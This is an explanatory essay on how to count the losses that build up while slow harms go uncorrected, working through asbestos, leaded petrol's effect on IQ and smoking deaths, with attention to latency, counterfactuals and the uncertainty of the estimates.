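# The losses that build up before a slow harm is corrected

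## What the toll of delay is and how it is counted

Some products and practices harm people slowly. The injury appears years after exposure, or builds up in amounts too small to notice, while the benefits are obvious from the start. Leaded petrol, cigarettes, cars without basic safety equipment and asbestos are examples. In each case a few people warned of the harm early, but most governments took decisive action only decades later. The correction lag is the time from a stated starting point, such as the first credible warning, to the action that effectively stops the harm. The toll of delay is the part of the loss from exposure during this lag that earlier action would have prevented.

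People draw opposite conclusions from these histories. The encouraging one is that societies do correct such harms. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay on how AI will spread, lists industries in which firms once competed by neglecting safety, including steamboats, mining and meatpacking. It argues that this competition ended when regulation made firms bear the costs. The DA Leadership Institute's *AI & the automobile* (2026) similarly describes how society added speed limits, driving licences, seat belts and crash tests without giving up cars.

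The other reading starts with the people harmed in the meantime. *Conducting evaluations of evidence*, which came out of a 2021 workshop of over a hundred scientists and policy experts, refers to dozens of hazardous agents that regulators left largely alone for decades after the first warnings. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites tobacco as a case where companies drowned out independent research at the moments when policy might have changed. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) warns that AI, too, could do harm that accumulates through daily use.

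Both readings can be true of the same history, since a society can lose a great deal before it corrects a harm. Defenders of trial and error accept this but argue that the losses were worth bearing. Judging that argument requires knowing how large the losses were, which depends heavily on how they are counted.

### From first use to last death

A slow harm has an onset, a first warning, a point when researchers establish causation, a first effective action, an end of exposure and an end of damage. These can be far apart, as they are for asbestos. Gee and Greenberg trace its history, mainly in the United Kingdom, in *Asbestos*, a chapter of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001).

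Large-scale asbestos mining began in Canada in 1879. In 1898 Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported that asbestos dust was injuring workers' lungs and that its particles were jagged like glass. A year later a London doctor saw a patient who said he was the only survivor of ten people in his workroom. A government inquiry heard about the man in 1906, but it did not try to check his claim and left asbestos-related illness off its list of industrial diseases.

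Researchers then proved the harms of asbestos one disease at a time. A government study in 1930 found asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, in 66% of workers with 20 or more years in the job. In 1955 the epidemiologist Richard Doll reported ten times the expected rate of lung cancer among long-exposed workers at one factory. By 1964 most experts accepted that asbestos also causes mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen that normally kills within a year.

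Counting the toll of delay requires a date for when effective action came. Britain introduced the world's first asbestos dust regulations in 1931, but they covered only parts of the manufacturing process, and the authorities brought two prosecutions under them in 37 years. Britain decided to ban white asbestos, the last type in use, in 1998. Dating the correction to 1931 would give a short lag and miss most of the deaths.

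Exposure can continue even after a ban. Sweden tightly restricted asbestos from July 1982, and imports almost stopped. But in *The Tale of Asbestos in Sweden 1972–1986*, Westerholm, Remaéus and Svartengren (2017) describe how asbestos already in buildings and pipes continued to endanger maintenance workers and the public.

Damage continues after exposure stops because of latency, the time between exposure and the damage it causes. For asbestos, latency averages 20 to 25 years for lung cancer and about 40 for mesothelioma. Damage that has already been done but has yet to appear when exposure stops is called committed harm. The European Environment Agency writes of "pipelines" of consequences that nobody can stop. The agency's *Introduction* to the same volume cites a forecast of 250,000 to 400,000 asbestos cancers in western Europe over the following 35 years, all from past exposure.

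Latency also delays proof. A study needs 20 or 30 years of follow-up before an excess of cancers shows clearly, and by then factories have usually changed their dust controls, so the result describes conditions that no longer exist. Gee and Greenberg call this the "latency lacuna". In 1964 researchers cited workers from the regulated part of Doll's factory as evidence that the danger might be over, although too little time had passed for anyone to know. Latency therefore explains some of the lag between warning and proof, but the lag between proof and action has other causes. The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* accordingly treats the conditions for knowing about a risk separately from the conditions for controlling it.

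### The sum

The basic calculation is short. For each year of the lag, multiply the number of people exposed by the excess harm per person, then add up the years:

toll of delay = Σ (people exposed in year *t*) × (excess harm per person exposed in year *t*)

"Excess" means harm above what the same people would have suffered under the earlier action. Nobody can observe that directly. Most people who smoke and die of heart disease carry no mark showing whether smoking was the cause, so epidemiologists work from groups. Plass, Hilderink and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating risk factor attributable burden*, set out the usual procedure. Researchers define the exposure, measure how common it is, decide which diseases it causes, estimate how steeply the risk rises with the dose, and from these derive the share of cases due to the exposure. In the simplest case, where people are either exposed or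 not, the share is

*P*(*RR* − 1) / (*P*(*RR* − 1) + 1)

where *P* is the proportion exposed and *RR*, the relative risk, is the risk of exposed people divided by that of unexposed people. If 40% of a population smokes and smoking multiplies the risk of a disease by ten, the share is 3.6/4.6, or 78%. Of 10,000 deaths from the disease, about 7,800 would then count towards the toll of smoking.

The estimated toll can depend heavily on the method. Plass and colleagues cite a comparison of air pollution estimates for the Nordic countries that used the same exposure and health data but changed the curve linking dose to risk. Estimated annual deaths ranged from 1,800 to 18,000. They also point out that many studies match this year's exposure with this year's deaths, which is wrong for a harm that takes decades to appear. Where smoking has been falling, this tends to understate the toll, because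 the people dying now started when more people smoked.

Causes also overlap, so adding up the published tolls of several delayed corrections would count some people twice. Gee and Greenberg report that asbestos alone raised the risk of lung cancer 5-fold, smoking alone 10-fold, and the two together more than 50-fold. For a worker exposed to both, at 50 times the normal risk, avoiding asbestos would have removed four-fifths of the risk and avoiding cigarettes nine-tenths. Both figures are correct, but they add up to 170%. The same happens in whole populations. In Plass and colleagues' figures for the European Union in 2019, the separate shares for ischaemic heart disease add up to 269%. The standard remedy is to multiply the parts that each cause leaves unexplained and subtract the result from 1, which for the asbestos worker gives 1 − (0.2 × 0.1), or 98%. This assumes that the causes act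 independently.

### A ban in year 40

To illustrate how latency affects the toll, suppose that one million people a year start to breathe a certain dust, and 1% of them die of it exactly 30 years later. A credible warning comes in year 0, proof in year 20, and a complete ban at the start of year 40.

Of the people first exposed to the dust each year, 10,000 will die from it. Forty years pass between the warning and the ban, so exposure that begins in that period kills 400,000 people. Of these, 200,000 first breathed the dust after the harm had been proved.

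On the day of the ban most of these people are still alive. Only those who started in years 0 to 9 have reached the end of the 30 years, so 100,000 have died and 300,000 deaths are still to come, the last in year 69. Those 300,000 deaths are committed harm, which the ban cannot prevent, though better treatment might save some of these people. With steady exposure and a lag longer than the latency, the share of deaths still to come is the latency divided by the lag, here 30/40.

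The death rate does not show any of this. Ten thousand people exposed during the lag died in the year before the ban, and ten thousand will die in each of the next 30 years. A critic who judged the ban on its first decade would conclude that it had saved nobody. A minister deciding in year 20 faces the same difficulty, because none of the 400,000 has died yet and the evidence has to come from people who breathed the dust before the warning. Each further year of waiting adds 10,000 deaths that will occur 30 years later, while a ban imposes immediate costs on known firms. The European Environment Agency describes this imbalance as a general problem of acting on slow hazards.

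Real cases are more complicated because latencies vary from person to person, risk depends on the dose, some exposed people die of something else first, and the replacement for a banned material may also be harmful.

### Compared with what?

Every toll is the difference between what happened and a counterfactual, an alternative history in which something went better. Three counterfactuals are in common use: the harm never existed, action was immediate and complete, or action came as early as was politically and technically feasible. To see how much the resulting tolls can differ, suppose that people had been breathing the dust at the same rate for 40 years before the warning, and that after the proof a willing government would have needed five years to pass a law and find substitutes.

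| Alternative history | Deaths counted |
|---|---|
| The dust never existed | 800,000 |
| Complete ban at the warning, year 0 | 400,000 |
| Complete ban at the proof, year 20 | 200,000 |
| Feasible ban, year 25 | 150,000 |

The 800,000 is the attributable toll, all the losses the harm caused compared with a world without it. The other figures are avoidable tolls, the part of the attributable toll that a specific earlier action would have prevented, so each one has to state the action and its date.

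Published figures are mostly attributable tolls. The Global Burden of Disease study, the largest effort of this kind, compares actual exposure with a theoretical minimum, which for smoking is zero. *Knowns and unknowns on burden of disease due to chemicals* notes that such a baseline generally represents the lowest conceivable burden, whether or not it is achievable in practice. Murray and López, who devised the framework, distinguished theoretical, plausible, feasible and cost-effective minimum levels of risk and recommended the plausible one for future work, but the study kept the theoretical one. Quoting its totals as the toll of delay therefore overstates that toll, perhaps several times over.

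The term "avoidable burden" can also mislead. *Global, regional, and national comparative risk assessment* (Forouzanfar, Afshin and colleagues, 2016), the 2015 round of the study, uses it for the future disease that a change in exposure today could prevent. *Comparative quantification of health risks* illustrates this with a halving of exposure, after which part of the burden remains. The same calculation gives the avoidable toll of a historical delay if the date of the change is moved into the past.

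A few estimates do name the action. The International Ban Asbestos Secretariat's *The Precautionary Principle* quotes a Dutch calculation that a ban in 1965 instead of 1993 would have spared the Netherlands some 34,000 victims, or about 1,200 for each year of delay. The choice of 1965 is defensible, since most experts had accepted the link between asbestos and mesothelioma the year before. It is less clear whether a Dutch government could have passed a ban then. Westerholm and colleagues recount that the Swedish parliament rejected a motion for a total ban in 1972, partly because many organisations doubted that substitutes were available. An early survey found roughly 3,000 uses of asbestos. Yet imports fell rapidly in the following years, largely because employers and unions agreed to abandon asbestos products. This suggests that action became feasible years, rather than decades, after the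 harm was proven.

*Estimated Prevalence of Smoking and Smoking-Attributable Mortality Associated With Graphic Health Warnings* modelled the effect of picture warnings on American cigarette packs, which regulators had planned for 2012 but litigation delayed. In the model, starting the warnings in 2012 instead of 2022 averts 33.2% more deaths. The article acknowledges, however, that a scenario with no delay is unlikely to reflect how policy is really made.

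The starting date matters as much as the comparison. The asbestos lag up to the British decision of 1998 is 100 years if counted from Deane's report, 43 from Doll's study and 34 from the agreement on mesothelioma. Even the first death can be hard to date. *Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs* uses the first reported death because earlier deaths may have gone unreported, though it describes the gap as likely to be short.

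For its case studies, the European Environment Agency asked when the first credible scientific warning came, and wanted conclusions drawn in "the spirit of the times", without hindsight. Hindsight is hard to avoid. Deane's report stands out today because she was right. A government that acted on every warning of similar quality would also have acted on some that were wrong, and the toll does not include the harm from those mistakes. The agency looked for false alarms to include and found none it considered suitable, but its cases were already well-known hazards, so they cannot show how often early warnings turn out to be wrong. A count that starts at proof mostly avoids this problem, so it is the safer figure to argue from, though it leaves out people whom a more cautious government would have saved.

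### Deaths, IQ points and money

Losses are counted in different units, and adding them up can count the same loss twice. *Asbestos-Related Disorders in Germany* puts the yearly toll there at 1,600 deaths, an estimated 20,000 potential years of life lost and €500 million in expenses. The deaths and the lost years are the same loss, at about 12.5 years per death, and the number of years depends on how long one assumes the victims would otherwise have lived. The unit can also change how serious a delay looks. In the model of cigarette warnings, starting on time averts a third more deaths than starting late but gains 42.7% more years of life.

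The harm leaded petrol did to children is measured mainly in lost IQ points, which can be converted into deaths only if someone chooses an exchange rate. One option is to value both in money. *Costs, justice and innovation*, from the European Environment Agency's second volume of case studies, reports that losing one IQ point lowers lifetime income by 2 to 3%. Once economists have priced the points by lost income, adding that income to the lost points would count the same loss twice. This method also leaves out any benefit of intelligence other than earnings.

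Counting the toll in money also requires a discount rate, the yearly percentage by which economists reduce the value of future sums. American economists studying lead used 10%, one European study used none, and a later estimate used 1.4%. €1,000 of earnings lost 30 years from now is valued at €57 today at a rate of 10%, and at €659 at 1.4%. For slow harms, whose damage lies mostly in the future, the choice of rate can change the result more than any scientific uncertainty in the calculation.

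A short time window has a similar effect. In 1989 the US Environmental Protection Agency tried to phase out most asbestos products, but a manufacturer backed by trade associations successfully challenged the rule in court. According to Scientific American's *Asbestos Is Finally Banned in the U.S.*, the challengers argued the rule would save only three lives over 13 years, at a cost of at least $128 million. Thirteen years is shorter than the average latency of either asbestos cancer, so a count of deaths within that period would leave out most of the people the rule was meant to protect.

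## IQ points lost to leaded petrol

Leaded petrol harmed many more people than asbestos did, but each of them much less. Lead damages the developing brain, and children breathed it in from exhaust and swallowed it with dust. A typical child lost a few IQ points, which no parent or doctor could have noticed. Researchers can detect such a small loss only by comparing large groups of children, and they have to combine several uncertain numbers to estimate the total. The best-known estimate is 824 million IQ points for the United States, from *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood* by McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022).

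### Warnings, proof and bans

In 1923 fuel companies began selling petrol with tetraethyl lead, an additive that stops engines from knocking. In October 1924 five workers at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey died from exposure to the additive. The Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson warned in 1925 that lead would poison the public so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the government noticed. A committee appointed by the US Surgeon General reported in 1926 that it had found no good grounds for a ban, though it asked for further studies. Sales, which had been paused, resumed even though ethanol could also prevent knocking.

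Evidence about the general population came about four decades later. *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century* (Chen, Gazze and colleagues, 2025) recounts that by 1963 geochemists had found raised lead levels in Greenland ice and remote seawater, and concluded that lead from petrol had reached every part of the planet. In the following years, American authorities repeatedly lowered the threshold for "undue" lead exposure in children. *Low-Level Environmental Lead Exposure and Children's Intellectual Function* (Lanphear, Hornung and colleagues, 2005) gives the threshold before 1970 as 60 micrograms per decilitre of blood (µg/dL), a level that often came with colic, anaemia or brain disease. It fell to 40 in 1971, 30 in 1978, 25 in 1985 and 10 in 1991. A child with 35 µg/dL was below the threshold in 1975, but would have been at more than three times the 1991 threshold. According to *Human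 Health Risks from Low-Level Environmental Exposures*, the first convincing evidence that relatively low exposure reduces IQ came in 1979.

The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles from 1996. That was 71 years after Henderson's warning and 17 years after the evidence of 1979. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

For most American children, though, the improvement came well before the ban. New cars from the mid-1970s had catalytic converters to clean their exhaust, and because lead ruins these, drivers had to buy unleaded petrol. *Childhood Lead Poisoning* (Gould, 2009) reports that the average blood lead level in children aged 1 to 5 fell from 14.9 µg/dL in 1976 to 1.7 in 2006. McFarland and colleagues estimate that 99% of Americans born in 1976–1980 had more than 5 µg/dL as small children, compared with 24% of those born in 1991–1995.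 Britain's response to asbestos followed the opposite order, with regulation coming decades before effective action.

### From blood tests to a total

McFarland and colleagues began with a national health survey that has measured lead in young children's blood since 1976. They sorted 11,616 children surveyed up to 2016 into seven bands of blood lead, from under 5 µg/dL to 30 or more, and calculated the share in each band for each year. The survey did not run for most of the 1980s, so they estimated the missing years by drawing a straight line between the results before and after.

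No reliable national blood tests exist for the years before 1976, so McFarland and colleagues predicted blood lead for 1940 to 1975 from the amount of leaded petrol Americans used, which government records show for every year since 1933. Between 1976 and 1993, blood lead closely tracked petrol use. For example, the curve linking petrol use to the share of children with blood lead below 5 µg/dL accounts for 93% of the variation in that share. The researchers fitted a similar curve for each range of blood lead and applied it to the earlier petrol figures.

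McFarland and colleagues then converted blood lead into IQ using results from Lanphear and colleagues, who had combined seven long-term studies of 1,333 children in the United States, Mexico, Australia and Yugoslavia. Children with 30 µg/dL scored 6.9 points lower than similar children with 2.4 µg/dL. Most of the loss occurred at the lower levels, with 3.9 points lost between 2.4 and 10 µg/dL, 1.9 between 10 and 20, and 1.1 between 20 and 30. Gould had turned these results into a loss per µg/dL for each range (0.513, 0.19 and 0.11 points), and McFarland and colleagues adapted that table. With these numbers, a rise from 2.4 to 15 µg/dL lowers a child's IQ by 3.9 + (5 × 0.19), or about 4.9 points.

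Finally, they multiplied the loss in each band by the number of people alive in 2015 who had been in that band as small children. The total was 824,097,690 points, an average of 2.6 for each of 318 million people. The average loss was largest for people born in 1966–1970, at 5.9 points, followed by 5.7 for those born in 1971–1975 and 4.8 for those born in 1961–1965. People born in these 15 years made up a fifth of the population but accounted for about 346 million of the lost points, or 42%.

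Psychologists scale IQ tests so that the average is 100 and about two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115. Losing 5.9 points makes little visible difference to one person in the middle of that range. But if a whole generation lost that much, the share scoring below 70, the usual threshold for intellectual disability, would rise from 2.3% to 5.4%.

The weakest of the four steps is the prediction for the years before 1976. About two-thirds of the people with blood lead above 5 µg/dL were born in those years, including the three worst-affected groups. The method assumes that petrol and blood lead had the same relationship in 1950 as in 1980, although children also took in lead from paint, water pipes and food cans. McFarland and colleagues acknowledge that the method may miss some high exposures from paint and pipes.

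Blood tests from the time give some support to that suspicion. Chen and colleagues report that screening programmes between 1972 and 1975 found blood lead above 40 µg/dL in 11% of children, and that tests in another 27 cities found such levels in about 17% of children under 6. McFarland and colleagues estimate that only about 7% of children born in 1966–1975 exceeded 30 µg/dL. However, the screening covered particular places, so it does not establish how common such levels were nationally. Other evidence supports the method. Countries increased and then reduced their use of leaded petrol at different times, and blood lead fell with consumption about as much as it had risen with it.

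### What the 824 million includes

The total of 824 million points covers only people who were alive in 2015. It leaves out everyone who grew up with leaded petrol and died before then, and it shrinks as more of the people who lost points die. McFarland and colleagues project 709 million points for 2030, or about 2.0 per person. The total falls because the generations with the most lead are dying and children with much less are taking their place, not because anyone regains intelligence. A total for everyone who ever lost points would be larger and could never fall. The average of 2.6 points per person is also slightly too low, because it divides the loss by the whole population, including about 17 million people born before 1940 for whom the study made no estimate.

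The total also includes lead from every other source, because a blood test measures lead without identifying where it came from. The study's curve gives a rough idea of petrol's share. It implies that without leaded petrol about 13% of children would still have had more than 5 µg/dL, compared with practically all of them at the peak. Petrol was therefore responsible for most of the high levels. But lead from paint, food cans and industrial emissions was falling in the same years, so a curve based on petrol alone overstates petrol's effect. In the 1960s, the share above 5 µg/dL without leaded petrol would probably have been higher than 13%.

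It is even harder to say how many of the 824 million IQ points were lost because of delay. Everyone in the study was born in 1940 or later, so a ban in 1926 would have prevented almost all of the loss from petrol. The loss due to delay is much smaller if the delay is counted from a later date. About 170 million of the Americans alive in 2015 had more than 5 µg/dL of lead in their blood as small children. Roughly 74 million of them were born after 1970, around the time the official threshold was first lowered. Only 34 million, or a fifth, were born after 1980, by which time there was convincing evidence that low levels of lead affect IQ.

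Even a complete ban in 1980 would not have protected all 34 million, because some of them lived with lead paint or lead pipes. So most of the damage to American children's IQ came after the first warnings but before the proof. Counting only the losses after the proof is a safer basis for an argument about delay, but it gives a total far below 824 million points.

But the proof came late partly because of the earlier decision. After 1926 and into the 1960s, the industry paid for most of the research on the safety of leaded petrol, and nobody tested large numbers of ordinary children for subtle effects. Counting the losses only from 1979 treats the damage of those decades as unavoidable, although a government that had paid for independent studies might have found it much sooner.

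### How much IQ a microgram costs

All of these totals depend on the link between blood lead and IQ, and the 2005 study behind it had faults. Sell, Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying uncertainty*, point out that it mistakenly used performance IQ, which covers only the non-verbal tests, instead of full-scale IQ. It also converted the blood lead values of one of the seven groups incorrectly. Lanphear and colleagues published a correction in 2019. Another team reanalysed the same data in 2013 but chose its control variables with an automatic procedure that statisticians have long criticised. Sell and colleagues rate that reanalysis as having a high risk of bias.

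Sell and colleagues searched for newer evidence and combined twelve studies. They found a loss of 2.45 IQ points for each unit of the natural logarithm of blood lead, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.08 to 3.82. Each doubling of blood lead therefore means the same loss, about 1.7 points, whether from 2 to 4 µg/dL or from 10 to 20.

American children averaged about 15 µg/dL in 1976, and by 2006 the average had fallen below 2. The loss from a rise from 1 to 15 µg/dL is

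2.45 × ln(15/1) = 2.45 × 2.71 ≈ 6.6 IQ points

with a range of 2.9 to 10.3. The slope that Lanphear and colleagues originally reported was 2.70, which gives a similar answer.

| Rise in blood lead (µg/dL) | IQ points lost, Lanphear and colleagues | IQ points lost, Sell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 4.3 (2.7 to 6.0) | 3.9 (1.7 to 6.1) |
| 5 to 15 | 3.0 (1.8 to 4.1) | 2.7 (1.2 to 4.2) |
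| 1 to 15 | 7.3 (4.5 to 10.1) | 6.6 (2.9 to 10.3) |

The new evidence supports the old estimate, but less firmly than the similar averages suggest, because results varied widely across the twelve studies. Three found practically no effect, while two found a loss of nearly 6 points per log unit. Sell and colleagues calculate that a further study in a new population could plausibly find anything from a loss of 6.5 points per log unit to a gain of 1.5. Some of this variation doesn't count against the estimate, since two of the studies that found practically no effect were of children with very little lead in their blood, which makes an effect hard to detect.

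A more worrying sign is that the less precise studies tended to report larger losses. This can happen when researchers publish striking results but not weak ones, in which case 2.45 would be too high. The twelve studies also include the 2013 reanalysis, so they are not fully independent of the older data. Leaving out the two studies with a high risk of bias, one of which is that reanalysis, lowers the estimate to 2.14 and makes it less certain, but the interval, from 0.60 to 3.68, is still above zero.

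Applying the new slope to the 1970s also involves some extrapolation, because the children in nine of the twelve studies averaged less than 4 µg/dL, far below the levels of that decade. The 2005 data are more useful here because half of those children had reached 18 µg/dL or more at some point.

For the 170 million Americans who had more than 5 µg/dL of lead in their blood as children, a rough recalculation with Sell and colleagues' slope gives a loss of about 670 million IQ points compared with a childhood level of 2.4 µg/dL. This uses the midpoint of each exposure band and 35 µg/dL for the highest. The confidence interval runs from about 300 million to just over 1 billion. If the comparison is with 1 µg/dL instead, the central figure rises to about 1.03 billion, because small differences at low lead levels have a large effect on a logarithmic curve. The published estimate of 824 million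 lies well within these ranges, but only its first digit is meaningful.

### Lead and poverty

Children with more lead in their blood differ from other children in ways that also affect IQ. Poorer families more often live in old houses with lead paint and near former industrial sites, and their children do worse at school for many reasons. Race also complicates the comparison in the United States. McFarland and colleagues note that in the 1976–1980 survey, white children aged 3 to 5 averaged 14.9 µg/dL and Black children 20.8. Researchers who fail to separate the effects of poverty from those of lead will overestimate how much lead lowers IQ.

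In the 2005 study, each log-unit increase in blood lead was associated with a loss of 4.66 IQ points before adjustment. Adjusting for the mother's IQ and education, the child's birth weight, and how much stimulation the home offered reduced the estimated loss to 2.70 points, so more than 40% of the apparent effect came from differences between families. Better measures of family life might reduce the estimate further.

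Ernhart (2006), who had worked on one of the seven studies, objected in *Effects of Lead on IQ in Children* that the 2005 analysis relied on blood tests taken close to the IQ test because these had the strongest link with IQ. That link might reflect family circumstances that the analysis had not fully controlled for. Lanphear, Hornung and colleagues (2006), in *Lead and IQ in Children*, replied that the investigators, who originally included Ernhart, had agreed in advance to use whichever measure predicted IQ best. The choice matters less than this exchange might suggest, because the other measures in the 2005 analysis gave slopes between 2.04 and 3.04.

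A more serious doubt concerns the lowest blood lead levels. Van Landingham et al. (2020) reanalysed the same studies and concluded that below 5 µg/dL the influence of family background may exceed the reported effect of lead, or at least hide it. Because the curve is steepest at the bottom, about three-fifths of the 6.6 points come from the rise from 1 to 5 µg/dL. A sceptic who accepted the evidence for higher levels but assumed no harm below 5 µg/dL would put the loss at 15 µg/dL at 2.7 points, less than half the usual estimate. Van Landingham et al. do not show that lead is harmless below 5 µg/dL, and they say the data are too limited for reliable predictions at low doses.

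Researchers can avoid this problem by studying changes in lead exposure unrelated to a family's circumstances, such as a new regulation that reached some areas before others. Some of these studies, which economists call quasi-experiments, have used programmes that inspect homes for lead paint, and others the removal of lead from petrol. Trejo, Yeomans-Maldonado and Jacob (2024), in *The Effects of the Flint water crisis on the educational outcomes of school-age children*, cite three studies of paint programmes in which lead lowered children's later mathematics and reading scores. A Swedish study that Chen and colleagues describe found that childhood lead exposure reduced the share of people who finished secondary school.

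Quasi-experiments seem to find larger effects of lead on cognitive ability than ordinary studies do. Chen and colleagues cite a comparison of five quasi-experiments that estimated the effect by both methods from the same data, and the quasi-experimental estimates were consistently higher. If poverty explained most of the link between lead and ability, those estimates should have been lower.

A likely reason is that lead leaves the blood within weeks, so a single blood test is a poor measure of a child's exposure. Random errors in measuring exposure make its effect look weaker than it is. In these five studies, that bias was larger than the opposite bias from poverty, which makes ordinary estimates too high. This is good evidence that the harm is real and that adjusted estimates do not greatly exaggerate it, but it comes from only a few studies, mostly in rich countries, and many of them measured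 school results rather than IQ.

Researchers using quasi-experiments can also mistake the effect of something else for the effect of lead. In 2014 Flint, Michigan, changed its water supply, and lead from old pipes entered the tap water. Trejo and colleagues found that mathematics scores then fell by 0.14 standard deviations, about eight times the drop expected from earlier studies, given the small average rise in blood lead. But children in homes with copper pipes did about as badly as children in homes with lead pipes, so the stress and disruption of the crisis probably harmed schoolchildren's results more than the lead did. Removing lead from petrol caused no comparable upheaval, so studies based on it are less likely to have this problem.

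### Mental illness

The McFarland team later used the same approach to estimate the effect on mental health. Their December 2024 study, described in Duke Today's *20th Century Lead Exposure Damaged American Mental Health*, combined the blood tests, petrol records and population figures with published links between childhood lead and psychiatric symptoms. The team estimated that lead had caused 151 million cases of mental disorder by 2015. Duke Today gives this as the number of Americans affected, but one person can have several disorders. According to the researchers, the effect on most people was distress too mild to make them seek treatment.

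This estimate is less secure than the one for IQ. It has the same problem with the years before 1976, and the evidence that lead causes mental illness is weaker. *Association of Childhood Lead Exposure With Adult Personality Traits* followed 579 people with blood lead measurements from age 11. By age 38, those who had measured above 10 µg/dL scored 2.3 points higher on a general scale of psychiatric symptoms than those below it, after adjustment for family background. The scale has the same spread as an IQ test, and the confidence interval, from −0.02 to 4.62, just includes zero. The psychiatric cases also can't simply be added to the IQ points, because lower ability and poorer mental health may partly reflect the same damage.

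### Lead worldwide

The largest estimates are for the whole world in 2019. WYSO's *A new study says the global toll of lead exposure is even worse* describes a study by the economist Bjorn Larsen and Ernesto Sánchez-Triana of the World Bank, who estimated that children under 5 lost 765 million IQ points that year. Low- and middle-income countries accounted for 95% of the loss. Children there lost an average of 5.9 points each, the same as Americans born in the late 1960s.

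The 765 million points are close to a yearly loss, while the American 824 million built up over 75 years of births. At 5.9 points each, the loss in poorer countries corresponds to about 124 million children, roughly the number born there in a single year. Petrol is also not the main source of the loss. Almost every country had stopped selling leaded petrol for cars by 2019, though some of its lead remains in soil and dust. The World Bank's *A World Without Lead* names the recycling of old car batteries as the largest source of lead pollution today, and lists spices, paints, cosmetics and toys among the others.

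Estimates of the monetary cost differ widely. The World Bank estimates that these children will lose $1.4 trillion in income over their lives. Chen and colleagues, who include everyone under 20, estimate $3.4 trillion a year, with a range of $780 billion to $4.9 trillion depending on the assumptions. The uncertainty is greatest where children have little lead in their blood. In their central estimate, lead costs young Europeans 4.2% of lifetime earnings, but in their lowest estimate only 0.4%. For young Africans the figures are 12.3% and 5.3%. The dispute about levels below 5 µg/dL therefore matters much more for Europe than for Africa.

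Lead also kills adults, mainly through heart disease and strokes, but estimates of these deaths differ by a factor of six. For 2019, Larsen and Sánchez-Triana put them at 5.455 million and the Global Burden of Disease study put them at 850,000. *Trends in global burden of diseases attributable to lead exposure* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2022) used that study's data to trace all deaths from lead, which rose from 0.53 million in 1990 to 0.90 million in 2019 while countries were giving up leaded petrol. Growing and ageing populations can produce such a rise even when exposure falls.

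The two counts of deaths differ mainly in which effects of lead they include. The Global Burden of Disease study counted only deaths that lead causes by raising blood pressure. Larsen and Sánchez-Triana also counted deaths from other effects, such as hardening of the arteries, by applying a model based on American data to the whole world. Michael Brauer, who led the work on lead for the 2019 round of the Global Burden study, told WYSO that he questions their figure. But his own team's preliminary estimate for the next round was 1.57 million deaths, nearly double its earlier one.

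The lower figure of 850,000 is probably too low, because it leaves out some of the ways lead damages the heart and arteries. If the higher figure is right, lead causes more than a quarter of all deaths from heart disease and strokes worldwide. That figure assumes that lead has the same effect on hearts in India or Nigeria as in the United States, although diets, smoking and medical care differ. American stock car races used leaded petrol until 2007, and Chen and colleagues cite a quasi-experimental study which found that lead pollution from the races increased deaths among elderly people. The study supports the claim that lead in the air kills adults, but it cannot establish how many deaths lead causes worldwide.

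Some of the deaths in 2019 were nevertheless a delayed result of leaded petrol. The body stores lead in bone and can release it decades later, and most of the people who died of heart disease in 2019 had lived through the years when petrol contained the most lead. Neither estimate separates these deaths from those caused by lead from batteries, cookware or paint.

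## Smoking deaths after the cause was known

Researchers proved early that cigarettes were harmful, and most of the deaths from smoking came afterward. Lead, by contrast, did most of its damage to American children before researchers had proved that low levels were harmful. Smoking therefore gives a better measure of what a society can lose after it learns the cause of a harm, though the measure still depends on when the cause became known and how quickly anyone could have acted on that knowledge.

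### 1950, 1954 or 1964

When Alton Ochsner was a medical student in 1919, lung cancer was so rare that he got a special call to attend one patient's autopsy. By 1939 he was a chest surgeon with many such patients, and he and a colleague wrote that smoking was probably a cause. *The Health Consequences of Smoking* (2014), a CDC review for the US Surgeon General, describes this and other early warnings, which were not yet proof.

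Better evidence came in 1950, when five research teams published studies comparing the smoking habits of lung cancer patients with those of people without the disease. All five found a strong link between smoking and lung cancer. But *The 2014 Surgeon General's Report* (Alberg, Shopland and Cummings, 2014) recounts that scientists disagreed about whether to trust such comparisons, because the result depends on whether the group without the disease is typical of the population.

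In a cohort study, researchers first record who smokes and then wait to see who dies. In June 1954 the American Cancer Society announced that among some 180,000 older men, heavy smokers were dying of lung cancer at 5 to 16 times the rate of similar non-smokers. A study of British doctors found much the same. A later review, *Molecular mechanisms of the preventable causes of cancer in the United States*, gives 1954 as the year scientists considered the link proven.

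Critics could still suggest that some third factor, such as a gene, made people both smoke and develop cancer. In 1956 the statistician Jerome Cornfield pooled 14 studies and found that smoking multiplied the odds of lung cancer by about 7.5. He and others replied to the critics that a gene could explain all of that increase only if it were at least 7.5 times as common among smokers as among everyone else, and nobody had found a factor that came close. British and American expert groups accepted smoking as a cause in 1957, 1958, 1959 and 1962.

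In January 1964, after reviewing 29 studies of patients and 7 cohort studies, the Surgeon General's committee also concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men. It said only that the data for women pointed the same way. The committee's organisers had picked ten scientists who had never taken a strong public position on the question, including two whom the tobacco industry had suggested, and at least two of the ten smoked heavily.

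The best date for the proof is 1954, because by then two kinds of study with different weaknesses had reached the same conclusion. But 1964 is the safest date to argue from. After that year, no government could claim that the experts were divided, and the panel that reported then included industry nominees, so it is hard to accuse it of rushing to judgement.

*The hazards of smoking and the benefits of cessation* (Jha, 2020) reports that smokers who quit before the age of 40 avoid more than 90% of the extra risk of death they would face if they continued. Americans born from 1915 to 1924 were all under 40 in 1954, and all of them had turned 40 by the end of 1964. For the smokers among them, the decade between the proof and the official report was the last in which quitting would have removed nearly all of the danger. Cigarette consumption in the United States dipped in 1953–1954 but then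 rose sharply, peaking in the early 1960s at about 4,400 cigarettes a year, or 12 a day, for every adult, including nonsmokers.

### Six models of lung cancer

The most careful estimate of the deaths after 1964 covers only lung cancer. *Impact of Reduced Tobacco Smoking on Lung Cancer Mortality* (Moolgavkar, Holford and colleagues, 2012) compared what happened in the United States with two alternative histories. In the first, there was no tobacco control, which here means everything that discouraged smoking from the mid-1950s on, including news of the dangers. In the second, every smoker quit for good in 1965 and nobody started after that.

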